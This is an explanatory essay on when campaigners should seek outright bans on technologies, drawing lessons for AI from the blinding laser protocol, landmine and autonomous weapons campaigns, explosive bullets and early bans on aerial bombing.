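# When to Seek an Outright Ban on an AI Application: Lessons from Earlier Campaigns Against Technologies

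## What counts as a ban and what counts as success

A technology ban is a rule that forbids people to make, hold or use a technology. Such rules are old. The ancient Indian Laws of Manu forbade poisoned arrows, and a council of the Catholic Church forbade the crossbow in 1139. In recent decades, campaigners outside government have often pressed for new bans, and some now want to ban the most capable artificial intelligence.

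Advocates who fear a technology can ask governments to prohibit it, or they can accept that it will exist and ask for limits on its use. A demand for prohibition may win nothing, because states that value the technology refuse. Governments grant limits more readily, partly because limits may change very little. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to control weapons from antiquity to the present. They found that complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better than rules that allowed it only in some circumstances, since everyone can see what a complete ban requires. But a weapon's military value mattered most, and states have been reluctant to give up weapons that promised a critical advantage.

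### Kinds of rule

In ordinary speech "ban" covers several legal devices, and a campaign can slide from one to another without noticing.

| Kind of rule | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright ban | Forbids a technology, or a use of it, altogether, with no case-by-case permission | The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons |
| Restriction | Allows a technology but limits who may use it, where or how | A 1980 protocol let armies lay landmines, within limits on where and how |
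| Moratorium | Bans something for a fixed time or until stated conditions come about | An 1899 declaration against dropping explosives from balloons ran for five years |
| Conditional prohibition | Forbids an act unless the actor first meets a stated condition | A 1936 protocol forbade submarines to sink a merchant ship before its crew and passengers were in a place of safety |
| Positive obligation | Imposes a duty to do something, in place of a prohibition on a category of objects | A proposed duty to keep a human in control of a weapon's attacks |

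A moratorium ends for everybody at once, when the date arrives or the condition is met, while a conditional prohibition stays in force and each actor has to satisfy the condition every time. Drafters of a positive obligation have to define what counts as compliance rather than define a forbidden object. A positive obligation can also be combined with a ban. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, a review of past agreements by the Canadian peace group Project Ploughshares, points out that recent disarmament treaties often require their members to help the survivors of a weapon as well as give it up.

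A ban is pre-emptive if governments adopt it before the technology is widely used. Such bans are rare for weapons. According to Project Ploughshares, states usually act only after a war has shown them a weapon's harm, and the 1995 ban on blinding lasers is the major exception.

Whether a rule counts as a ban or a restriction also depends on how broad a category one has in mind. The 1995 protocol bans lasers meant to blind people permanently but permits "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily. It is therefore a total ban on permanently blinding lasers and a modest restriction on lasers as a whole. Scharre and Lamberth found something similar in the treaties on landmines and on cluster munitions (bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives). The operative sentence in each is absolute, with the words "never under any circumstances", but the definitions contain the exceptions that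 states needed before they would agree. We therefore can't tell whether a campaign won "a ban" without checking how the text defines the banned thing.

### What a ban covers and whom it binds

A ban can apply to a technology's research, development, possession, transfer or use. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of chemical weapons in war but not their possession, so a government could comply and still keep a stockpile ready for use. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention extended the ban to developing, producing and stockpiling them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly restricts transfer, to keep nuclear weapons from spreading to more states. A ban on research, as in some national laws on human cloning, applies earliest and gives up the most knowledge.

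The setting a ban covers can matter as much as the stage. Police forces use expanding bullets, which many armies have renounced since an 1899 declaration. Police may also use tear gas on rioters, although the Chemical Weapons Convention bars soldiers from using it on enemy troops, a result that Scharre and Lamberth call perverse.

Rules also differ in whom they bind. A treaty binds the states that join it. A national law binds people and companies inside the country's borders and usually nobody outside them. A city ordinance may bind only the city's own departments, as many American ordinances on facial recognition do. Some arrangements aren't legally binding at all. The Australia Group, formed in 1985, is an informal club of governments that restrict exports useful for making chemical and biological weapons, and Scharre and Lamberth rate it generally successful. They conclude that an agreement's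 legal status has had little or no bearing on whether it worked.

### Four measures of success

Four separate questions apply to any ban. Did the legislature or the conference adopt it? Did the actors who matter join, meaning those who make the technology or would gain by using it? Do they comply? Does the rule last?

Past agreements have failed on each of these counts. States tried to ban submarines at a naval conference in 1921 and 1922, but the ban never came into force. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons came into force, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The main naval powers signed the 1936 rule on submarines, but their compliance collapsed once they were at war. The United States and the Soviet Union both joined the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and destroyed the missiles it covered, but the treaty did not survive the rivalries of the twenty-first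 century.

Scharre and Lamberth reduce all this to one test, which is whether arms control restrains what states do. They treat success as a matter of degree, since almost every agreement has some violators, and they class the 1997 landmine treaty as generally successful. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom they quote, applies a stricter test. She says it would be difficult to call a ban successful if most of the world ratified it but the states that make or use the weapon did not. The United States, Russia and China have never joined the landmine treaty. The two tests therefore give different answers about whether the treaty worked, and there is no neutral way to combine the four measures into one score.

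Adoption is the measure of success most likely to mislead, because it comes first and makes the news. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) gathered 224 studies of what treaties had achieved and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. The exceptions to the finding in its title were treaties on trade and finance and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. This finding is an average over very different kinds of treaty, so it cannot predict how a particular weapons ban will fare, but it is a reason not to assume that a signed treaty will achieve its aims.

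### Whether the ban caused the restraint

High compliance can also be misleading. Suppose sixty states have no use for a weapon and forty want it. The sixty sign a treaty banning it, and the forty don't. Every member complies, but the treaty hasn't changed any state's behavior.

Researchers had found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) largely accepted this finding but rejected the inference that enforcement hardly matters. They argued that states often write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway.

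Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, tried to measure how much a treaty constrains its members, using Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's treaty. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. After allowing for the conditions that lead states to sign, von Stein found that the legal commitment itself did little to constrain them. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can admit mostly willing states and still constrain them afterward, and objected that von Stein's statistical method rested on strong assumptions. Neither study was about weapons. Governments may be tempted to break a promise about payments in any bad year but may never be tempted to break one about an exotic weapon, so it is, if anything, harder to tell whether a weapons ban has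 constrained its members.

Abstention from a technology can show that a rule is strong only if somebody wanted the technology. A ban on something useless will look like a success regardless. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, from the research group AI Impacts, collects more informative cases, in which an actor might have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would have harmed others.

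Even when states were tempted to use a banned weapon and held back, the ban may not have been the reason. Armies in the Second World War mostly refrained from using gas on the battlefield, as the 1925 protocol required. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of this restraint to fear of retaliation, since Germany used poison gas extensively during the war but never against a power that could respond in kind.

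It is possible to be too sceptical about whether an abandoned technology was viable. *Paths Untaken*, by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (Verfassungsblog, 2022), lists dozens of technologies that states or inventors delayed or dropped, including radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the thirty-odd nuclear weapons programmes that governments started or considered. Maas argues that some of the people who abandoned these technologies thought they were viable, though observers looking back tend to assume they never were. The motives for abandoning them included cost, bureaucratic infighting and, in a few cases, sincere worry about risk or treaty commitments. In England, the mistaken belief that Parliament had outlawed mechanised sawmills acted like a ban and helped to keep inventors away from them for centuries.

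The best evidence of whether a rule changed behaviour is what actors were doing before it and what outsiders did after it. The rule probably had an effect if a government cancelled a working programme, or if states that stayed out went ahead with the technology while comparable members did not. If neither members nor outsiders ever built it, the rule's effect is hard to judge.

### Five campaigns

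Five modern campaigns supply most of the evidence on when to seek a ban.

- **Blinding lasers:** in 1995 states banned lasers designed to blind permanently, before any army had used them in war, and the ban has held.
- **Landmines:** in 1997 sympathetic governments and campaigners produced a treaty against anti-personnel mines, which most states joined, though several of the largest military powers stayed out and five European members bordering Russia have since left.
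- **Autonomous weapons:** since 2012 campaigners have sought a treaty against weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action, and by November 2026 they had not obtained one.
- **Human cloning:** an attempt at a worldwide treaty, begun at the United Nations in 2001, ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration, while many countries outlawed reproductive cloning in their own law.
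- **Facial recognition:** in 2019 San Francisco forbade its police and other city departments to use the technology, and other American cities followed, some of which later loosened their rules.

### The laws of war and the CCW

Three of the five campaigns concern weapons, and their arguments draw on two principles of the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law.

The rule against unnecessary suffering protects soldiers by forbidding weapons that injure them more than is needed to put them out of the fight. Scharre and Lamberth give the example of a bullet that leaves glass in the body. An ordinary bullet would stop the soldier just as well, and the glass only makes the wound harder to treat, since X-rays do not show it.

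The rule of distinction protects civilians by requiring attackers to distinguish them from combatants and to aim only at combatants and other military targets. A weapon is indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, if attackers cannot direct it at a military target or cannot confine its effects to one.

Both principles apply to every weapon, including those no treaty mentions. But they are general, and states disagree about what they rule out, so states sometimes negotiate a treaty on a particular weapon.

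The main standing forum for doing so is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a United Nations treaty of 1980. Its full title refers to weapons that are "excessively injurious" or have "indiscriminate effects", the same two principles (Convention text, 2005). The Convention is a framework, and the substance is in five protocols on undetectable fragments, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. States choose which protocols to accept. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, counted 125 parties to the Convention in January 2021 and 109 to the protocol on lasers.

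The CCW decides by consensus, so any state can block a proposal by objecting. Human Rights Watch criticizes this in *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021). According to Rosert, the custom began in 1980, when delegates adopted the Convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. Article 8 of the Convention provides that later protocols should pass "in the same manner as this Convention", and delegates have since read that as requiring consensus.

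Lawyers and diplomats dispute how firm the custom is. Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute, writing on the blog Disarmament Insight (2011), accepted that a new protocol in effect needs consensus but argued that lesser decisions, such as which of two drafts to work from, do not. Rosert goes further and wants the conference to adopt a two-thirds rule. The UN's legal office advised in 1995 that the conference was free to choose another voting procedure. Rosert concedes, though, that states are more likely to obey a rule that all of them accepted. In terms of the four measures, a consensus forum makes adoption harder but makes it more likely that any rule that passes will include the states that matter.

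The custom also governs the talks on autonomous weapons. The expert group that conducts them had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument "by consensus", without prejudging what kind of instrument it would be (UN, 2025). In November 2026 the CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva to decide what should follow. Midway through, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States was among those opposed to a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and the conference ended without one (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the meeting, welcomed the same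 outcome as a significant step forward because states had agreed to begin drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons.

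## Inherent harm and harm that depends on use: the ban on blinding lasers

Campaigners for a ban often argue that a technology is bad in itself, so that no rule about its use could make it acceptable. In 1995 that argument succeeded against lasers designed to blind.

### Two kinds of harm

Harm is inherent if it follows from a technology working as intended, regardless of who uses it or how. Harm is indirect if it depends on who uses the technology, how they use it, or what happens later. One test for inherent harm is whether it would still occur if the technology worked exactly as designed and was used by a careful, law-abiding person.

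A poisoned arrow is an easy case of inherent harm. The poison is there to make the wound worse, and even a careful archer can't shoot an enemy with the arrow without poisoning them. That doesn't make poisons themselves inherently harmful. Doctors prescribe warfarin, which is also a rat poison, to prevent blood clots.

A rifle is harder to classify. It is designed to send a bullet where the user points it, and a target shooter can use one for a lifetime without hurting anybody. But when a soldier fires it at an enemy, the purpose is to wound. The harm is inherent in that use, yet the laws of war do not prohibit rifles, because they allow soldiers to wound each other. Campaigners must therefore show both that a harm is inherent and that people should refuse to accept it, even in war.

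A camera does what its designers intended as soon as it records an image. Someone may later use the image for blackmail or to track down a dissident, but a careful user would not, so the harm is indirect.

Whether a technology is inherently harmful depends largely on how it is described. Lasers built to blind people are inherently harmful, even though lasers in general are not. A campaign can therefore target an inherent harm by narrowing its description of the technology to the harmful purpose, but everything outside that description stays legal.

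Lawyers draw a similar line. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, quotes the rule that the law forbids all use of a weapon that inherently causes unnecessary suffering. Under the same rule, if a weapon causes such suffering only in certain cases, the law forbids its use in those cases.

Inherent harm is also easier to stigmatize than harm that depends on use. The political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argued in a 1998 book on advocacy networks that campaigns do best when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and when a short, clear causal chain links someone's act to the victim. Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, draw on the same book to argue that a campaign's message should be simple, concrete and emotional. The message "blinding is cruel" meets all three criteria, and the causal chain has a single link because the laser beam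 injures the eye directly. A photograph does harm only if somebody stores it, somebody else searches for it and an official acts on the result. A defender of cameras can propose a safeguard at each of those steps, and each proposal is an argument for restricting cameras instead of banning them.

Blinding lasers were nearly certain to cause harm because of how the eye focuses light. The cornea and lens let through wavelengths of roughly 400 to 1,400 nanometres and focus them on the retina, so even a low-energy laser can destroy sight in a fraction of a second. But many military rangefinders, which use a laser to measure the distance to a target, work in the same band. The campaign therefore could not distinguish blinding weapons from rangefinders by their physical properties alone.

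### From science fiction to a draft treaty

Sweden raised the issue at two conferences of government experts in the mid-1970s but found no significant support, according to Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014). In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed a resolution at an international Red Cross conference that would have declared it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Louise Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations, writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that a few states with an interest in the weapons objected and most of the rest thought such weapons were science fiction. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons.

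To establish the facts, the ICRC then held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. The first was about whether anyone was likely to make the weapons on any scale, and whether they would usually blind the people they hit. The second covered the technical and medical details. The third compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of regulation had argued that it was better to be blinded than killed. At the last meeting, in April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries discussed the law. They disagreed about whether existing rules already forbade blinding, but the vast majority wanted a specific treaty rule.

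The meetings gave the campaign comparisons between blinding and other war injuries. Peters reports an estimate that half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, whereas blinded soldiers never do. No prosthesis could restore lost sight, and experts thought that a silent, invisible weapon would cause more psychological breakdowns among troops.

Many officials were unmoved. Doswald-Beck recalls that they accepted armies should spare civilians but found it hard to believe there were limits on the damage one could do to soldiers in battle. The case for a ban was also harder to make because blinding lasers would neither kill nor strike indiscriminately.

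In 1993, France created an opening by asking for a conference to review the CCW. Governments wanted the conference to deal with landmines, and they left room for other subjects only because Sweden kept pressing. In September 1994 the ICRC published a brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918... Lasers 1990s?*, whose cover showed men blinded by poison gas in the First World War. The picture was a clever choice, since a campaign against a weapon that armies have not yet adopted has few victims of its own to show. By January 1995, 25 states supported a protocol, and the United States was the only delegation opposed to having one at all.

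### Why the United States changed sides

US Army lawyers concluded in 1988 that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser was lawful. By 1995 the United States had spent more than $400 million on battlefield laser weapons, according to estimates cited in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995). The most advanced was the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier fired from an M16 rifle and which could permanently blind people up to a kilometre away. The Army described it as a device for disabling enemy optical equipment.

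Several events in 1995 changed the American position. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair, with a sales leaflet that listed injuring enemy soldiers' eyes among its major applications. Doswald-Beck thinks this discouraging news helped the campaign, because ministries that had thought the weapons were a distant prospect could now see one for sale. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American programmes, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, in favour of a ban. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of war. Peters quotes one of his officials, Jan Lodal, who said that many people were uncomfortable with the weapons and that there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for them.

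On 31 August the Army awarded a $16.8 million contract for the first Laser Countermeasure Systems. The reversal came the next day, when Perry announced that his department prohibited the use of lasers specifically designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations on a ban. The review conference opened in Vienna on 25 September, and on 5 October, while delegates were finishing the text, the Pentagon ordered the Army to end the programme. The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October.

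The Army cancelled a weapon it had just paid to produce, which is better evidence than most arms campaigns have that they changed a government's behaviour. Lodal's remark weakens this evidence somewhat, because senior American officers hardly wanted the weapon.

### What the four articles say

The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) is only four articles long, but negotiators fought over nearly every phrase.

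Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, which means the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. During the negotiations, France took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second purpose. The United States said the word covered weapons for which blinding was only one function. At the ICRC's urging, the drafters wrote the American reading into the text, so the ban applies whether blinding is a weapon's "sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions".

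The same article forbids states to transfer the weapons to anyone, but it does not forbid developing, making or keeping them. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require a way of checking compliance, and that there was no time to negotiate one.

Article 2 deals with all other lasers. An earlier draft would have forbidden soldiers to use any laser to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident with a rangefinder would face war crimes charges. Germany answered that the potential victims of blinding mattered more than potential war criminals. The final text instead requires governments to take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness, including by training their troops.

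Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including the use of lasers against optical equipment. The reference to optical equipment, added late, is the protocol's weakest point. A laser aimed at a camera on a tank damages the camera, but one aimed at a soldier's binoculars passes through them and blinds the soldier. Doswald-Beck argues that such blinding is deliberate and direct, so nobody could honestly call it incidental. Peters agrees, but regards the wording as a significant exemption for weapons that in fact target the eye.

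Article 4 defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight, with no prospect of recovery. It sets the threshold at visual acuity below 20/200, measured using both eyes. Someone at that threshold has to stand 20 feet away to see what a person with normal sight sees at 200. A leading specialist on laser injuries told delegates that this was the wrong test. Acuity scores measure blur, as in cataracts, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Several delegations still insisted on a number so that they could tell whether someone had violated the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed a number too. The threshold looks like a rule whose breach anyone can recognize, but it fits the injury badly. A soldier who lost one eye and kept good sight in the other would apparently not meet the definition.

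The protocol treats the main military uses of lasers as follows.

| Laser | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the unaided eye permanently | Use and transfer banned; development, production and possession not banned |
| Rangefinder, or designator that guides a bomb to its target | Legal, if the state takes feasible precautions against blinding |
| Dazzler, meant to blind temporarily | Legal, with the same precautions |
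| Laser for use against sensors and optical equipment | Legal in general; use against binoculars disputed |
| High-energy laser that burns its target | Outside the ban unless designed to blind |

Without these exemptions there would probably have been no agreement. In his announcement, Perry called lasers "absolutely vital" to the American military, and Sweden itself said it had no intention of denying anyone laser technology. The bottom row of the table is no longer hypothetical, because in August 2026 the US military used a laser to shoot down three drug-cartel drones near the Mexican border (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*).

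Dazzlers show how much the ban depends on a laser's purpose. Doswald-Beck points out that a laser that dazzles people at one distance will permanently blind them at a shorter one.

### Members and compliance

The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. By March 2025, 111 of the Convention's 128 parties had joined it, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, a list kept by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). China, Russia and the United States are among them. In 1995 the Pentagon believed that Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria were interested in converting commercial lasers into weapons against eyes and sensors. Of those five, only Iraq has joined the Convention.

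Compliance has been very good, as far as anyone can tell. Rebecca Crootof, in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* (2015), wrote that no signatory had ever violated the protocol and no state had used such weapons in armed conflict.

The second half of that claim is a little too strong. At least two American service members suffered laser injuries in the 1991 Gulf War. Ratnasabapathy (1995), in *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, describes an American soldier who was looking through a rangefinder when he saw a flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost his sight. The ICRC called him one of the first known victims of a blinding laser weapon. But an ordinary laser rangefinder can cause the same kind of injury, so the case does not establish that Iraq had a weapon built to blind. These injuries also happened before the ban.

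In the most prominent recent accusation, the Philippine Coast Guard said that a Chinese coast guard ship had blinded members of a Philippine crew with a laser on 6 February 2023 (Radio Free Asia, *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser*, 2023). Even if the accusation is accurate, it doesn't describe a breach of the protocol, because the blindness was temporary and the two countries were not at war. New weapons will raise harder questions. *China's LY-1 Laser Weapon under Protocol IV* (Hera, Daniel and Miftahur, 2026) discusses a Chinese laser with more than one use, and contrasts China's obligations with the position of Indonesia, which never joined the protocol.

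Nobody inspects for compliance. Austria proposed an article requiring members to consult each other about suspected problems, but negotiators ran out of time for it. The ban's good record therefore rests on the absence of reported violations. This is reasonable evidence that the weapons haven't been used on a battlefield, since victims would turn up in hospitals, but much weaker evidence that laboratories haven't built them.

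An early challenge to the protocol's scope failed. Within weeks of its adoption, an American army lawyer wrote that states had meant to outlaw only the mass blinding of soldiers, and that blinding an individual remained legal. Two members of Congress protested that this would make the protocol meaningless, and in May 1996 Perry rejected the lawyer's reading. He added that the Pentagon did not intend to spend money on weapons it could not use, even though the protocol did not forbid making them.

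### A model or an exception

Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, written in 2015 for diplomats discussing autonomous weapons, presents the protocol as a model for banning weapons in advance. It argues that states acted out of revulsion at the injury, before there were many victims, and that the ban did not harm legitimate laser technology. It cites in support the Martens Clause, part of the laws of war since 1899, which protects people by the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience" where no treaty covers their case.

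Human Rights Watch also appeals to self-interest, arguing that even a strong army was better off if nobody had blinding lasers. Experts at the ICRC's meetings expected the weapons to spread quickly, because they would be light and, once mass-produced, about as cheap as rifles. Rich countries would have kept them to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most.

Crootof replied that the ban succeeded because the weapon was dispensable. Armies that gave it up could still use dazzlers, which often achieve the same military purpose, and they knew exactly what they were giving up. Autonomous weapons can react faster than any human and work where no human could survive, so states will be far more reluctant to give them up. Dispensability was one of several conditions she listed for a successful ban, and she thought autonomous weapons met almost none of them.

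The two sides disagree less about the facts of lasers than they appear to. Human Rights Watch concluded in 1995 that the weapons' military utility was "very limited". They needed a clear line of sight, and they added little to an army that already had long-range guided weapons. But Human Rights Watch can fairly answer that the weapons did not always look marginal. US military studies in the early 1980s called battlefield lasers "highly effective force multipliers", and in 1995 the Army planned to buy about 2,500 Laser Countermeasure Systems. Perhaps a weapon starts to look dispensable when a campaign forces officers to say what they need it for, though that helps the campaign only if the officers have no good answer.

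Human Rights Watch concedes that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, and concludes that a ban on autonomous weapons is all the more urgent. Crootof objects that the same difference makes states less willing to agree to one. Both could be right, since the first claim is about the value of a ban and the second is about its likelihood. As a precedent for what states will accept, the laser case supports Crootof's view. It shows that states will ban a weapon in advance when they can do without it, but it offers little evidence about weapons they think they need.

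Other critics think the ban itself was a mistake. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest essay in Just Security, points out that the law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but permits one that burns the soldier to death. It questions whether being dead is really better than being blind, and calls the ICRC's picture of blind people as unable to work or live independently out of date, "if not heartless". More broadly, it argues that banning a named weapon ties the law to the science and emotions of one moment. It considers it wiser to regulate effects and allow any technology that soldiers use in keeping with the general laws of war.

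Supporters of the ban had answered the first part of this argument in 1995, when American delegates made it. Human Rights Watch replied that nobody was developing blinding lasers as a humane substitute for killing, and that soldiers would blind an enemy and then shoot, so the laser would make killing easier. Peters added that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. For most casualties, then, the alternative to being blinded was a wound that might heal.

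As for the complaint about outdated science, Article 4 partly allows for change because it covers only irreversible and uncorrectable blindness. If surgeons learned to restore sight destroyed by lasers, the ban would narrow.

It is still somewhat odd that states banned blinding lasers but not lasers that burn people, which also cause terrible injuries when they work as intended. If inherent harm were enough to produce a ban, states would have banned both weapons. Crootof calls the distinction "morally bizarre" but thinks it can be explained, because states had other ways to do what a blinding laser would have done.

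## Usefulness and timing: explosive bullets and bombing from the air

Crootof explains the laser ban by saying that states gave up a weapon they could do without. Morton Royse made a similar claim in a 1928 book on aerial bombardment, writing that the laws of war restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness". If Royse was right, campaigners will succeed only against weak weapons, whatever they do.

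Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, surveyed attempts to regulate weapons from poison and the crossbow to nuclear bombs, and concluded that effectiveness may matter more than anything else to whether a weapon can be regulated. One kind of effectiveness is access, the ability to reach enemies whom other weapons can't. Flamethrowers and other incendiary weapons can reach soldiers inside fortifications, and states have agreed only to limit their use near civilians, despite the terrible burns they cause. The other kind is the power to decide a war, which is why nuclear-armed states have refused any specific rule against using nuclear weapons. Gas and germ weapons, in Watts's view, offered little of either, and states banned them.

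### Usefulness as a forecast

Royse's rule is hard to apply because governments vote on a new weapon before anyone knows how effective it will be. They have only forecasts, which differ between states and are often wrong. Campaigners can also dispute the forecasts, as those against landmines later did.

Britain reversed its policy on bombing from the air as its expectations of the technology changed. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, then the British Army's commander-in-chief, urged the armed forces to look into dropping bombs from balloons, arguing that better weapons could make up for small numbers. Britain refused to ratify a ban that year. By 1907 British officials feared that aircraft would threaten the navy's supremacy, and Britain supported renewing the ban it had rejected.

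Bombing came to look more effective over those eight years, so by Royse's rule British support for a ban should have fallen. Instead it rose, because Britain expected its rivals to gain more from bombing than it would. A state may therefore want to ban a weapon because it looks powerful. That helps a campaign find allies, but the states that expect to gain from the weapon can still refuse to join the ban.

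Forecasts matter most when governments make a rule early. The researcher Neil Renic presented a project on timing at an Oxford University seminar. It separates rules that states make before a weapon is used in battle from rules made while it is new and not yet widespread, and from rules made after long and wide use. The project's 2025 article on the first group examined whether the value of acting early justifies the difficulties. The researchers had few examples to choose from and took three with different outcomes: explosive bullets, bombing from the air and blinding lasers.

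The research found that governments in every period weighed a weapon's expected usefulness against moral objections, and that expecting a weapon to be very useful could help a ban as well as hinder it. Campaigners who had no victims to show compared the new weapon to one that people already condemned. The boldest finding was that early rules almost always have some value, even when they fail, because later negotiators can build on them.

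### Explosive bullets

In 1863 the Russian military invented a bullet that exploded when it hit something hard, for use against ammunition wagons. By 1867 it had a version that also exploded when it hit something soft, such as a human body. The Russian government did not want to use this bullet or let another country benefit from it, according to *St Petersburg Declaration relating to Explosive Projectiles, 1868*, on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. The government called a conference of military delegates in St Petersburg, and nineteen states signed the resulting declaration.

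The *Declaration Renouncing the Use, in Time of War, of Explosive Projectiles* (1868) states that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and that disabling as many men as possible is enough to achieve it. Under this reasoning, a weapon that needlessly worsens the suffering of disabled men, or makes their death inevitable, goes beyond that aim and is therefore contrary to "the laws of humanity". The Declaration was the first treaty to state the rule against unnecessary suffering.

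The drafters drew a narrow ban from this broad principle. The signatories renounced projectiles under 400 grammes that were explosive or carried inflammable substances. The weight limit made the rule easy to apply and left artillery shells legal.

The ban covered only wars between members, and it lapsed if a non-member joined the fighting. Britain had wanted this limit. It relied on technology to make up for a small army, and the limit left it free to use explosive bullets in its colonies. The signatories also reserved the right to agree on further rules as science improved their weapons.

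Within thirty years of the 1868 declaration against explosive bullets, British officers found that their new rifle made small wounds that rarely killed at once. In the late 1890s, a factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, began making a bullet that expanded inside the body. When critics raised the matter in Parliament in 1898, the government replied that the bullet was legal because it did not explode. It had more trouble answering the charge that the bullet violated the spirit of the declaration.

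At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, the British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, argued that "civilized" soldiers stop fighting when wounded but that a "savage" does not. The chairman of the commission considering the ban replied that its wording resembled language Britain had approved in 1868. The conference adopted the ban over British objections. British commentators complained that rival powers merely wanted to take away a useful British weapon, which was partly true. By 1907 Britain had accepted the ban, against the wishes of some of its officers, because it worried about its reputation.

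The declarations remain the two treaties that specifically regulate bullets, according to Finabel (2026), an organisation that promotes cooperation among European armies.

The bullets fit Royse's rule only loosely. Explosive bullets had some military use, and Britain insisted that it needed expanding ones, but armies could fight well with ordinary bullets. The case shows that states will give up a moderately useful weapon, which the laser ban did not show, but we cannot infer from it whether they would give up a decisive one.

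### Bombs from balloons and aeroplanes

The same conference in 1899 discussed bombing from the air, which armies had hardly tried. Delegates first considered a permanent ban, but after an American delegate reopened the question, they settled on five years. The *Declaration (IV,1), to Prohibit, for the Term of Five Years* applied to bombs dropped from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature".

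Delegates objected to bombing from balloons because nobody could aim from one, and they limited the ban to five years because they expected airships that could bomb more accurately soon. The moratorium was poorly designed because it was due to end just as bombing was expected to become useful, when states would have the strongest reason not to renew it.

The ban expired in September 1905. Two years later, at the second Hague conference, France, Germany and Italy opposed renewing it. In 1910 the lawyer Arthur Kuhn attributed their opposition to the progress each had made in aeronautics. The conference still adopted a new declaration, to last until the close of a third peace conference, but Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify it, according to lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons, 1907*. The third conference never met, so the declaration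 never expired. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs & Trade's entry for the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* still lists it as "In Force".

In practice the declaration restrained almost nobody. In November 1911, during Italy's war with the Ottoman Empire, an Italian airman dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, on targets near Tripoli. Italy had not joined the declaration. The declaration also did not apply in the First World War, because not all the states at war had ratified it.

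Delegates in 1907 also added the words "by whatever means" to an existing rule against bombarding undefended towns, so that it covered attacks from the air. The rule applied in the First World War, but both sides found ways around it. *The dark legacy of Nuremberg* (von Bernstorff and Mensching, 2023) describes two: governments called their raids reprisals for the enemy's violations, and lawyers borrowed an exception from the law of naval warfare that let ships shell military stores in an undefended port.

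In 1922 and 1923, lawyers and officers from six countries met at The Hague and drafted rules for air warfare. Article 22 prohibited bombing to terrorize civilians. Article 24 allowed attacks only on military objectives and forbade bombing towns away from the fighting on land. No state adopted the rules, although a writer for the U.S. Naval Institute (1934) still considered them "the best thought so far set in form." At the disarmament conference of 1932 to 1934, the United States proposed abolishing bombers, but the proposal failed, partly because some delegates thought civil aircraft would make such a ban worthless.

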